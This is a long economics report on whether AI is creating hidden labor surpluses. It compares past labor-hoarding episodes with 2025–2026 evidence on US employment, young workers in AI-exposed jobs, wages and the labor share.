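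Firms in the least productive quarter before the crisis were almost four times as likely to take the subsidy as those in the most productive quarter, and firms short of cash were also more likely to use it. Three years after entering the program, workers from unproductive firms were doing no better than people laid off by similar firms, while workers from productive firms were doing significantly better.

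Like bank loans to zombie firms, the subsidy also kept workers away from healthier employers. In areas where an additional 1 percent of workers were on the program, firms that could not use it employed about 0.9 percent fewer people. Only 0.03 jobs were lost elsewhere for each job saved. Using a model based on these estimates, Giupponi and Landais calculate that without the program, Italian unemployment would have been 1.8 percentage points higher but the economy would have been about 2 percent more productive.

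Swiss evidence is more favorable. Daniel Kopp and Michael Siegenthaler compared firms in the Swiss subsidy scheme with firms whose applications officials had rejected, and concluded that the scheme prevented dismissals rather than postponing them. But Switzerland's slump was short. This kind of subsidy can save jobs permanently if demand returns but otherwise may only delay their loss, and managers applying for it cannot be sure that demand will return.

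### The pandemic schemes

In the spring of 2020, governments used short-time work on an unprecedented scale. According to Giupponi and Landais, 15 percent of employees in Germany, 31 percent in Italy and 35 percent in France were on short-time work in April. During the financial crisis, the share of the working-age population on short-time work never exceeded 4 percent in these countries.

Britain had no such scheme but set one up in weeks. The state paid 80 percent of the wages of employees whom firms sent home, up to £2,500 a month, and covered almost nine million people at the peak in May 2020. More than a million people were still on the program when it closed at the end of September 2021. Unemployment kept falling that winter because employers were short of staff, though many economists had expected it to jump.

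American employers cut 22 million jobs in two months. Congress tried to preserve jobs through the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent businesses about $800 billion and forgave most of the loans if they kept up their payrolls. David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the program preserved two to three million years of employment, at a cost of $170,000 to $257,000 per year. Most of the money went to owners, creditors and workers whose jobs were not at risk.

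Restaurants and airlines needed their staff again as soon as pandemic rules allowed customers back. The pandemic schemes therefore show how many surplus workers a government can keep on payrolls, but not how long it would keep them there if the work had disappeared for good.

### Europe since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, energy prices rose steeply and European growth stalled, but firms kept hiring. In 2023 the euro area's output grew by about half a percent and employment by about 1.4 percent, so output per worker fell by roughly 1 percent. Economists at the European Central Bank argued in 2024 that firms could afford to hoard labor because their profit margins were high and inflation had cut the real value of wages. Employers had also struggled to find staff after the pandemic and did not want to face the same difficulty again.

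Labor hoarding caused only part of the fall in output per worker. Health care, education and public administration were adding jobs, and these services typically have lower measured productivity than factories. People were also working shorter hours than before the pandemic.

German firms held on to workers longest. The economy shrank in 2023 and 2024, yet employment reached a record of about 46 million in 2024. For 2025, the government doubled the maximum duration of short-time work to 24 months. Industrial companies were still hoping for a recovery, although expensive energy, Chinese competition and the switch to electric cars suggested that some of their sales would not return.

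Industrial employers then began to shed workers. German industry lost 7.1 percent of its regular jobs between the end of 2018 and the end of 2025, more than a third of them in the last year, according to ifo Institute data reported in EconoTimes' *Germany's Industry Shed 496,000 Social Security-Covered Jobs* (2026). The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Employment in the manufacturing sector fell by 177,000* (2026) shows that growth in other sectors no longer made up for these losses, so total regular employment fell by 108,000 in 2025.

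The cuts continued in 2026. At the end of June, manufacturers employed 144,100 fewer people (2.7 percent) than a year earlier, and the car industry had its smallest workforce since 2005, according to trend (2026). Industrial production in June was only 0.5 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Destatis' *Production in July 2026* (2026). The two figures don't cover exactly the same firms, but together they suggest that output per employee rose by about 2 percent, as it would if firms were shedding surplus workers. Production then fell another 1.1 percent in July, so some of the job cuts may be a response to falling sales.

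Most of this happened without mass dismissals. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, found that industrial employment fell because firms hired fewer people and replaced fewer of the employees who left.

AI had little to do with these events, but the German case resembles the scenario that would matter for AI. Employers treated a lasting change as temporary, kept their staff for two or three years and then slowly reduced their workforces. Throughout that time, Germany's total employment showed little sign of the trouble in its factories.

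### The episodes side by side

The table lists what caused each surplus and how it ended. The figures for American factories combine Fay and Medoff's survey with Fair's estimate of how fast firms shed surplus workers.

| Episode | What had changed | Size of the surplus | How long firms held on | What ended it | Speed of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American factories, 1980–82 | Demand, temporarily | 8% of blue-collar hours, half of them in other useful work | About a year | Job cuts and new orders | Half gone in about 14 months |
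| American firms, 2001 and 2007–09 | Demand, plus a disputed amount of automation | Unknown; payrolls fell 2% and 6% | Possibly since the previous recession | Recession | Job cuts lasted 30 and 25 months |
| Germany, 2008–09 | Demand, temporarily | Output per worker down 7%; 1.5 million on short time | One to two years | Export orders returned | Little release needed |
| Italy, 2009–14 | Demand, for years | Almost 5% of the workforce on short time in 2013 | Usually 12 months per firm | Subsidy ran out | Almost immediate |
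| Pandemic, 2020–21 | Closures, temporarily | 15% to 35% of employees in Germany, Italy and France | Up to 18 months in Britain | Reopening | Little release needed |
| Japan from the early 1990s | Demand, for years | About 4% of employees in 1999 | Most of a decade | Bank failures | About a decade |
| German industry since 2022 | Demand and competition, probably for good | Unknown | Two to three years | Hopes of recovery faded | About 2.7% of jobs a year |

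When demand fell temporarily, most of the surplus labor was absorbed because the work came back. These episodes are therefore weak evidence of how long employers would keep people whose work had gone for good. When the loss lasted, firms let workers go when the money ran out or when they stopped expecting a recovery, and the pace varied widely. The Italian arrangements ended all at once at a fixed deadline, while Japanese and German firms with no deadline let their workforces shrink over years.

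None of these is a clear case of machines taking over work. The American recessions come closest, but nobody has measured how much surplus labor firms kept during them.

AI also affects a firm's finances differently from a slump. Falling sales drain a firm's cash, which is why so many of the Italian firms needed a subsidy to keep their staff. Software that does half the work doesn't reduce sales. A profitable firm with little competition could therefore keep surplus workers for longer than most of the employers in the table, and its managers would have no drop in orders to make them reconsider how many people they need.

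## What do the job figures of 2025 and 2026 show?

The United States is a good place to look for firms in that position, because its output is growing while employment barely changes. In November 2026, payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs, although analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and the unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

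### The national totals

The fall in payrolls is too small to be statistically significant. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the release for October, a monthly change has to reach about 122,000 jobs to be significant. But job growth had already been slow, averaging 48,000 a month, or about 0.4 percent a year, in the 12 months before October.

Unemployment can stay low even if employers create almost no jobs, when fewer people are looking for work. The unemployment rate fell in November because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 people, and over the past year the labor force has shrunk by a million.

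Economists disagree about what is holding job growth back. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thinks employers have nearly run out of people to hire, which would give them a reason to hoard the staff they have. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union sees an economy with little hiring and little firing. The pay data fit Long's view better, because hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, and employers desperate for workers would normally have offered more. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation.

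Output per hour outside farming was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the government's November productivity report. That is about the average annual growth since 1947, so machines do not seem to be replacing people at an unusual pace across the whole economy. But hidden displacement would not raise output per hour either, because employers would still be paying for the surplus hours. The average working week was 34.4 hours in October, slightly longer than a year before, so employers were not cutting hours overall.

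### Where output rose and payrolls fell

Larger changes appear in the industries that use AI most. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026), a trade magazine article, compares output and jobs in the information sector, which includes software publishing, telecoms and data processing. Between the end of 2022 and the middle of 2026, the sector's output rose 35 percent and its number of jobs fell 10 percent. Output per job rose 50 percent (1.35 ÷ 0.90 = 1.5).

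That level of output per job is about 19 percent above the sector's 2005–22 trend. If the sector was on trend at the end of 2022, the trend alone would have raised output per job by about 26 percent, roughly half of the total increase.

Eric Basmajian of EPB Research grouped the information, professional services and finance industries, the three that use AI heavily. Their output per worker has grown about 5 percent a year since the end of 2022, up from a trend of 2.2 percent. In the rest of the private economy, growth rose only from 0.9 to 1.4 percent. The three industries account for about 15 percent of jobs.

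Heavy use of AI does not always go with a shrinking workforce, at least in the short run. Among the sectors that use it heavily, information lost about 33,000 jobs from August to October 2026, but professional and business services have added 269,000 since October 2025.

AI may not be the main reason for the job losses in information either. The article cites John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times*, who found that productivity barely rose in Britain, Canada or continental Europe, and that the American turn came in 2022, when interest rates were rising and before today's AI agents existed. Part of the sector's output also comes from data centers, which can add servers without hiring many people. The sector has also shed jobs this fast before. Its payrolls fell by about a sixth in the three years after their peak in early 2001, when the dot-com boom collapsed, and by about a tenth between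 the end of 2007 and the end of 2010.

Many technology companies also hired too many people during the pandemic. If they could later cut those workers without losing output, the workers were surplus because of overhiring, not AI. The investor Marc Andreessen has argued that companies are heavily overstaffed and that AI gives them an excuse to cut. If he is right, the recent job losses come partly from earlier overstaffing.

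Economists at Goldman Sachs found that American industries outside manufacturing that rely more on AI have weaker job growth and higher unemployment. The differences are small so far. Joseph Briggs of Goldman estimated that employment in the most exposed industries ran about 10,000 jobs below its long-run trend over three months, and that construction linked to AI roughly offset the shortfall.

### 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

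A much larger estimate comes from comparing white-collar employment with its earlier trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The researchers extended the growth path of white-collar employment from 2005 to 2019 up to the present. On that path there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but there are 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or 4.5 percent.

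White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Had white-collar employment followed its earlier trend, it would have grown by 800,000 instead. The researchers believe this gap comes from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs. This is possible because the decline since 2023 is only about 2 percent, and far more white-collar workers than that resign or retire in three and a half years.

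The estimate depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing at its earlier rate. The gap opened over about seven years, so a slowdown of two thirds of a percentage point a year, for any reason, would produce all of it. Projecting the growth of the 1990s forward in the same way would have produced a large shortfall a few years after 2001, and projecting the growth of the mid-2000s would have produced one after 2008. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

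They also found that in industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while the share in the broader economy hardly changed.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on junior jobs comes from the payroll records of ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used these records to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, and sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure.

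Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell about 11 percent after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, while employment in the other three groups rose about 10 percent. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

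Older workers show no such gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. The youngest workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses barely affect the total. Across all ages, employment grew 4 percent in the most exposed group and 6 percent in the whole sample.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then separated hiring from departures and found that the gap came from hiring. Young people's departures from exposed jobs fell at least as much as their departures from other jobs, whereas they would have risen if employers were pushing young people out. Most of Anthropic's corporate customers gave a similar account in interviews.

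How people use AI in an occupation also matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted records of Claude use into uses that hand a task over to the machine and uses that help a person do it. Young people's employment fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation (a typical step between occupations) of the first kind of use. The second kind made no clear difference to the young, but it went with slightly faster job growth for workers over 40. That pattern suggests AI may be replacing beginners while helping experienced staff.

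Other researchers have found similar declines with different data. Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau found fewer young people entering industries with high AI exposure. Tucker used government records of jobs and hires, which cover nearly all private employers, not only those that buy payroll services from ADP. The records do not include occupations, so a software company's programmers and receptionists are counted together.

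Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger compared firms instead of occupations, using résumés and job advertisements covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms from early 2023, by about 8 percent after six quarters in the first version of their paper, while senior employment kept rising. The decline again came from slower hiring, not more departures. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) cites the study as support for the payroll findings. However, only a small minority of firms counted as adopters, and a firm that recruits AI specialists may have other reasons to want fewer beginners.

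*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that employment among graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI was initially down by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying sectors. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, compares this with graduating into a major recession, especially for those who studied computer science. In the ADP records, by contrast, base pay hardly differs by exposure. Both can be true, since a computer science graduate who takes a shop job earns less without changing what programmers are paid.

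### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

AI could not have caused a decline that began before employers had it. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used monthly unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in each broad occupation. The risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched, and leveled off after the launch. When Frank and colleagues accounted for interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began to raise in March 2022, exposure to AI after the launch explained almost nothing more.

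They also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gap opened before late 2022. Graduates whose courses were closer to what language models can do found work faster after ChatGPT's release and earned more in their first jobs, the opposite of what one would expect if AI had made their training worthless.

Unemployment claims are a poor measure of missed hiring, though, because someone who has never had a job usually cannot claim. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether interest rates explained the fall for young workers, by comparing occupations that had reacted similarly to earlier rate changes. The fall remained 18 percentage points larger in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. But their measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020, when rate changes mainly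 affected industries that make goods, so it may miss what higher rates did to software companies and banks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that some of the change came before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, employment of young people in exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to other jobs by mid-2020, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall returned it to its earlier level by late 2022. The remaining 17 came afterward, and the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked. If the fall were only a correction of pandemic hiring, it should have stopped when employment returned to its earlier level.

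Education poses a bigger problem for their result. When they compared only occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the 18-point gap shrank to 9. The same comparison in a sample of firms that starts in 2021 instead of 2018 shrank the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Perhaps the pandemic harmed students' education, or demand for graduates weakened for other reasons. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so comparing occupations with similar levels of education may also remove part of AI's real effect.

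The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The smaller figure could be due to chance. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by the same economists, attributes the difference between the two sources mostly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

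Remote work is another possible explanation, because beginners learn less when their colleagues are at home. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that controlling for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI and junior hiring. But in the payroll records, the gap also appears in occupations that people cannot do from home.

*What is really happening to jobs*, a review by economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), offers a reasonable compromise. Something other than AI probably started the employment decline for young workers in 2022, and AI may have prolonged it. In a version of the payroll study with more controls, the decline was not notable until 2024, when AI was much better and more firms used it.

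The review also finds little sign of trouble among exposed workers as a whole. Since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points for the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth. A separate review by Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls even claims of harm to particular groups premature. Brookings notes that researchers' measures of exposure conflict, and that exposed occupations also differ from others in pandemic hiring and in how easily people can do them from home.

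### What happened in Denmark

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official employment records. The workers came from 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, programming and teaching. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers who had adopted chatbots with workers who had not, before and after ChatGPT appeared. They found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 1 percent.

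Workers who used chatbots said they saved about 3 percent of their working time, or roughly an hour a week. They said they put more than 80 percent of that into other tasks and less than 10 percent into breaks or leisure. If those answers are right, AI created idle time equal to at most 0.3 percent of these workers' hours, or three surplus workers in a thousand. The real figure may be higher, since people have reasons not to admit to idleness, but even if all the time saved were idle, it would come to about 3 percent of their hours.

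Danish employers can dismiss people more easily than most in Europe, so strict job protection does not explain why employment held up. It more likely held up because early chatbots saved little time. Frank and colleagues cite a second round of the research, in which nearly everyone used chatbots where employers supported their use, yet there was still no measurable effect on earnings. That round provides little evidence about agents that complete whole tasks, which spread through workplaces later.

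### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Companies' announcements suggest much more displacement. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the reasons American employers give for planned job cuts. *Human Resources Director* reports that employers cited AI for 120,136 cuts in the first nine months of 2026, about 21 percent of the total and more than any other reason. In the first 11 months of 2025, they cited it for nearly 55,000 cuts, or 4.5 percent of the total.

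Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, argued in January that many companies were presenting ordinary layoffs as progress. Investors prefer to hear that a company is adopting AI than that it hired too many people or is losing customers. *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also quotes Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, who points out that many of these companies say only that they expect AI to cover the work. SIEPR's review adds that some companies may be cutting staff to free up cash for AI investment, in which case AI would be causing layoffs without doing any of the work of the people laid off.

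The announced cuts are also small compared with normal turnover. According to Oxford Economics, between 1.5 and 1.8 million Americans lose a job each month. The cuts announced in 2026 average about 13,000 a month, less than 1 percent of that.

Oxford Economics reasoned that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per remaining worker should be growing faster. In January it generally was not, but since then it has clearly done so in the information sector. This test works well for layoffs, but it cannot detect surplus workers who are still employed.

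### Which reading do the figures fit?

| Finding | Hidden displacement | Workers made more valuable | No real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer young people hired, older workers' employment steady | Fits if the older workers have time to spare | Fits if AI makes experience worth more | Fits if interest rates, education or remote work caused it |
| Information output up, payrolls down | Does not fit; the displacement is in plain view | Fits for those who kept their jobs | Fits if firms were undoing pandemic hiring |
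| Professional services adding jobs | Fits only if new staff have little to do | Fits | Fits |
| Danish workers save 3 percent of their time, with no change in pay or hours | Fits, but on a tiny scale | Fits weakly, since pay did not rise | Fits best |
| More layoffs attributed to AI | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits if AI is an excuse |

Another finding in the Stanford review fits the second reading. Firms that bought business AI products increased employment by 10 percent over the next two years, with most of the growth at the firms that spent the most per employee. But a firm that expects to grow is also more likely to buy new software, so AI may not have caused the hiring. The third reading still has defenders. According to the blog Noahpinion, most Americans expect AI to destroy jobs, but it keeps failing to do so.

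Gradual attrition would show up as a fall in hiring while employment of older workers stays steady, but it doesn't necessarily leave a firm with surplus staff. If 12 percent of a firm's staff leave each year, a surplus builds up only when the need for staff falls faster than that. When the need falls more slowly, the firm replaces some of the people who leave, and everyone still has a full job.

An employer that knows it has surplus workers should therefore stop hiring for the same work before it accumulates many. In the payroll records, hiring of young people into exposed occupations has slowed but not stopped, and total employment in the most exposed group is still growing. Attrition may no longer keep up with the surplus at some firms, but this is unlikely to be true of most. This reasoning doesn't apply to slack that nobody has noticed. A manager who doesn't know that a quarter of the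 team's time is free will keep replacing people who leave, so the hiring figures will look healthy.

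## Could the figures miss displacement that has already happened?

Job figures could miss displacement in two ways. Employers may already have cut jobs because of AI, but employment surveys may be too imprecise to show it. Or the jobs may remain while machines do much of the work. More precise surveys would solve only the first problem, because someone with little left to do still counts as employed.

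### Lost jobs that surveys could miss

Studies that compare employment in AI-exposed and unexposed occupations mostly find no clear difference, except among the youngest workers. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, asked how large a job loss such a comparison could miss.

In a national survey, American workers aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026. They estimated that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours, which works out to about 22 minutes saved for each hour of use. If employers had turned all the saved time into job cuts, the United States would have about 2 to 3.5 million fewer jobs.

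To find out whether the employment data rule this out, Meng and Chen repeated a comparison first made by the Budget Lab at Yale University. They used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the unemployment rate. In simplified form, the calculation has four steps:

1. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment grew about 1 percent more in the more exposed occupations than in the others. Occupations grow and shrink for many reasons, so the plausible range runs from about 5 percent less growth to about 8 percent more.
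2. If people use AI in proportion to their occupation's exposure, workers in the exposed group do roughly 13 percentage points more of their work with it.
3. At 0.36 hours saved per hour of use, those 13 points save about 4.6 percent of working time. If employers had cut jobs to match, employment in the exposed group would have fallen by about 4.6 percent relative to the others.
4. A fall of 4.6 percent is within the plausible range, which extends to a fall of 5 percent, so the comparison cannot rule it out.

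In Meng and Chen's units, the largest employment loss consistent with the data is 0.39 per unit of AI time, just above the benchmark of 0.36. In a similar comparison based on work by the economist Bharat Chandar, the corresponding figures were 0.45 and 0.35.

The comparison is too imprecise to detect an effect of this size, so failing to rule out the loss is not evidence that AI has destroyed those jobs. The best estimate is that exposed occupations grew slightly faster, and the range also allows for AI having created jobs. When Meng and Chen applied the method to 2015–19, before generative AI was in use, the largest loss they could not rule out was again 0.39.

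The result also depends on several assumptions:

- **AI use rises in step with exposure.** Across 22 broad groups of occupations, Meng and Chen found that it rose only about a quarter as steeply, though this estimate is itself imprecise. In that case exposed workers would use AI for about 3 percentage points more of their time, not 13. Turning all the saved time into job cuts would then lower their employment by only about 1 percent, which the comparison could not possibly detect.
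- **Each hour of AI use has the same effect on jobs in every occupation.** An hour saved in a call center may lead to more job cuts than an hour saved in a law firm.
- **Nothing else affected the two groups differently.** Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have done so.
- **Displaced workers did not move into the comparison group.** If they did, the measured gap would exaggerate the loss.

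The benchmark isn't a ceiling either. An automated phone line can replace staff without any employee reporting an hour of AI use.

Better records narrow the range of possible job losses. Meng and Chen calculate from the Danish research that, if only young workers lost jobs there, the losses could equal no more than about a third of the time saved. The American comparison should also become more informative as AI use grows. If exposed workers came to do 20 percentage points more of their work with AI, turning all the saved time into job cuts would lower their employment by about 7 percent, which a survey of the same precision could probably detect.

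### Heavy AI use without more output

Small time savings are hard to turn into job cuts. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports a survey in which people who had used generative AI in the previous week saved an average of 3.8 percent of their working time. At that rate, it takes about 26 users to free up the equivalent of one full-time job, and they may work in different departments. About half of users saved almost nothing, while a minority saved more than a fifth of their time. Five people from that minority would free up a whole job, so hidden displacement is most likely in offices where several of them work together.

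If employees did nothing useful with the time AI saved them, AI use would rise without raising output per hour. Across the economy, output per hour is still growing at about its usual rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports growth of 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent a year over the previous 12 years.

We can infer little about AI from this, because the effect would be small either way. If workers had turned every saved hour into output, output per hour would now be about 2.2 percent higher than without AI, or roughly 0.6 percent a year since ChatGPT's release. This year the bureau revised a single quarter's annualized growth rate by about as much, from 1.4 to 2.1 percent.

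Hidden displacement would be easier to detect in individual industries or firms. In the three industries that use AI most, output per worker has grown unusually fast, which is evidence against widespread idleness there. Elsewhere, flat output despite heavy AI use could mean that workers have too little to do, that the AI doesn't help, or that the work has improved in ways output figures don't capture.

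### Slower pay for people who stay

A firm that cannot easily dismiss people may let their pay fall behind instead. Suppose AI reduces an employee's marginal product from $5,000 a month, which is also their wage, to $4,665. If the firm holds back raises until inflation has cut the real wage by 6.7 percent, the wage again matches the marginal product. Slow pay growth can therefore be a sign of displacement, and it also makes surplus workers cheaper to keep.

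During 2026, Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, came to believe this was happening. In April, as Lichtenberg recounts, he was still writing that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". In July, Edlich and Slok's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 on Anthropic's index of how much of an occupation's work people do with Claude. After 2023, real pay in the highly exposed occupations fell 6.7 percent behind pay in the others. The gap was 10.7 percent in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and not significant in the highest-paid quarter. Edlich and Slok concluded that firms were profiting from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

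The evidence that pay fell behind is clearer than the evidence that jobs were safe. The best estimate is that employment in exposed occupations fell by about 6 percent relative to other occupations, with a plausible range from a fall of about 21 percent to a rise of about 11 percent. In exposed service occupations, where pay fell furthest behind, employment also fell significantly, by about 27 percent, although that sample was small.

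The study also measures average pay across an occupation rather than raises for the same people over time, so a change in who holds the jobs could move the average. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) also points out that data center construction has pushed up pay for electricians and builders, who are in the comparison group. If firms were keeping the gains from AI, their profit margins should be rising, but Slok concedes that margins outside the largest technology companies have not yet risen, according to The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls*.

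*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) provides stronger evidence of lower pay. It compares occupations near the top and bottom of the exposure range within knowledge-intensive industries, accounting for remote work and industry-wide shocks. By 2025, median hourly pay had fallen 4.9 percent further in the more exposed occupations, with no detectable change in employment. By 2026, pay for people starting new jobs had fallen 10.8 percent further.

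Azar and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't require surplus workers. Direct moves between jobs fell by more than a quarter in the more exposed occupations, and workers' decisions to leave became less sensitive to pay. Employers can pay less when their staff have nowhere better to go, even if each person produces at least as much as before. But when fewer people leave, any surplus that does exist will last longer.

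Other studies found different results for pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay by exposure, and *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) cites work by Johnston and Makridis in which pay and employment rose in the more exposed sectors. Johnston and Makridis compared sectors instead of occupations, so pay and employment could have risen in a sector while falling in some of its occupations.

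Slok still sees no sign of mass replacement. *AI Is Retraining Workers, Not Replacing Them* (Slok, September 2026) cites a New York Fed survey in which 34 percent of service firms using AI were retraining staff and only 4 percent reported layoffs. Retraining usually means a person's old tasks have changed, but the survey doesn't show whether the new tasks are worth the wage.

### The falling labor share

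The labor share is the part of the economy's income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). 2026 is on course to be the first year with a labor share below half since records began in 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, which covers businesses outside farming, was 53.0 percent, the lowest since 1947.

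Fully hidden displacement would not lower the labor share, although people often take a falling share as a sign that machines are replacing workers. After AI has made five of the ten report writers surplus, the ten still cost $60,000 a month and bring in $60,000. The share falls only if output grows and the wage bill does not. If clients buy 120 reports instead of 100 at the same price, revenue rises to $72,000 and the writers' share drops from 100 to 83 percent, with four writers still surplus.

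Labor hoarding in a slump has the opposite effect, raising the labor share, because sales fall faster than the wage bill. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by New York Fed economists, shows that the American labor share typically rose in recessions and fell in recoveries before 2000.

Those economists think the recent fall follows the same pattern. The share rose sharply when the pandemic began, then fell to 1.6 percentage points below its earlier level. It fell within industries rather than because activity moved to industries that pay out a smaller share of their income, as also happened after the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09.

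Most of the long-run decline in U.S. workers' share of national income also came before generative AI. The share was 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, likewise argues that the productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

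Technology may have contributed to the fall in labor's share of income since the pandemic. Garga and Olivei (2026), in *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline*, found that it played some role, and found less evidence that firms had gained market power. But labor's share fell in many industries, including ones that use little AI, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause.

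### Leaner newcomers and cuts after takeovers

New firms have no existing staff to protect, so if a start-up could match an established rival's output with half the people, the rival would probably be keeping workers it no longer needs. Slok notes that Americans are founding businesses at a record rate, but that rate doesn't measure how many people the new firms need for a given output. Small size isn't evidence of AI displacement on its own, because start-ups were shrinking long before generative AI. E. J. Reedy and Robert Litan found in *Starting Smaller; Staying Smaller* (2011) that new American businesses were opening with about five jobs, down from seven or eight in the 1990s. New firms can also manage with fewer staff because they buy in services that older firms provide for themselves and can choose the easiest customers.

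Takeovers come closer to an experiment, because a new owner may cut staff the old managers would have kept. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he reduced its staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500 in six months. The site kept running, but its advertising revenue roughly halved, so it is unclear whether output held up. The cuts also came too early for AI to have made those workers unnecessary.

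Deep cuts were common in buyouts before AI. In *The Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts* (2019), Steven Davis, John Haltiwanger and colleagues compared thousands of American firms bought by private equity between 1980 and 2013 with similar firms. Over two years, output per worker rose about 8 percent more at the acquired firms, while employment at those that had been publicly listed fell about 13 percent relative to similar firms. To find AI's effect, researchers would have to show that recent buyers are cutting deeper than this without losing more output.

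### Which reading does each sign support?

| Sign | Evidence so far | Hidden displacement | Workers made more valuable | No real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy AI use, flat output per worker | AI use is up to 6.3% of hours; output per hour is growing at its usual rate | Supports | Counts against, unless quality has improved | Supports |
| Slower pay for people who stay | Pay is 5–7% behind in exposed occupations, but no study here follows the same people | Supports weakly | Counts against, unless employers have gained power over pay | Possible if other causes explain the gap |
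| Falling labor share | 49.6% of income, a record low | Possible only if output has grown faster than pay | Possible if owners keep most of the gain | Possible, since most of the fall came before AI |
| New firms need far fewer people | Record business formation, but no matching figures on staff and output | Supports strongly | Counts against at the older firms | Counts against |
| Deep cuts after takeovers, no loss of output | Common before AI; no clear change yet | Supports strongly if the cuts are deeper than before | Counts against | Possible if the firm was already overstaffed |

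The signs that would best identify hidden displacement have the least data. To detect lost jobs, Meng and Chen want employment trackers to publish AI hours by occupation, so that nobody has to assume that the occupations most exposed to AI use it most.

The most informative missing figure for detecting surplus workers is how much a team's output falls when someone leaves and isn't replaced, which directly measures marginal product. Many employers could calculate it from records they already keep, such as staff lists and counts of claims settled or invoices processed. People usually resign for reasons unrelated to their team's workload, so researchers could compare how much output falls after departures on teams that use AI heavily and on teams that hardly use it.

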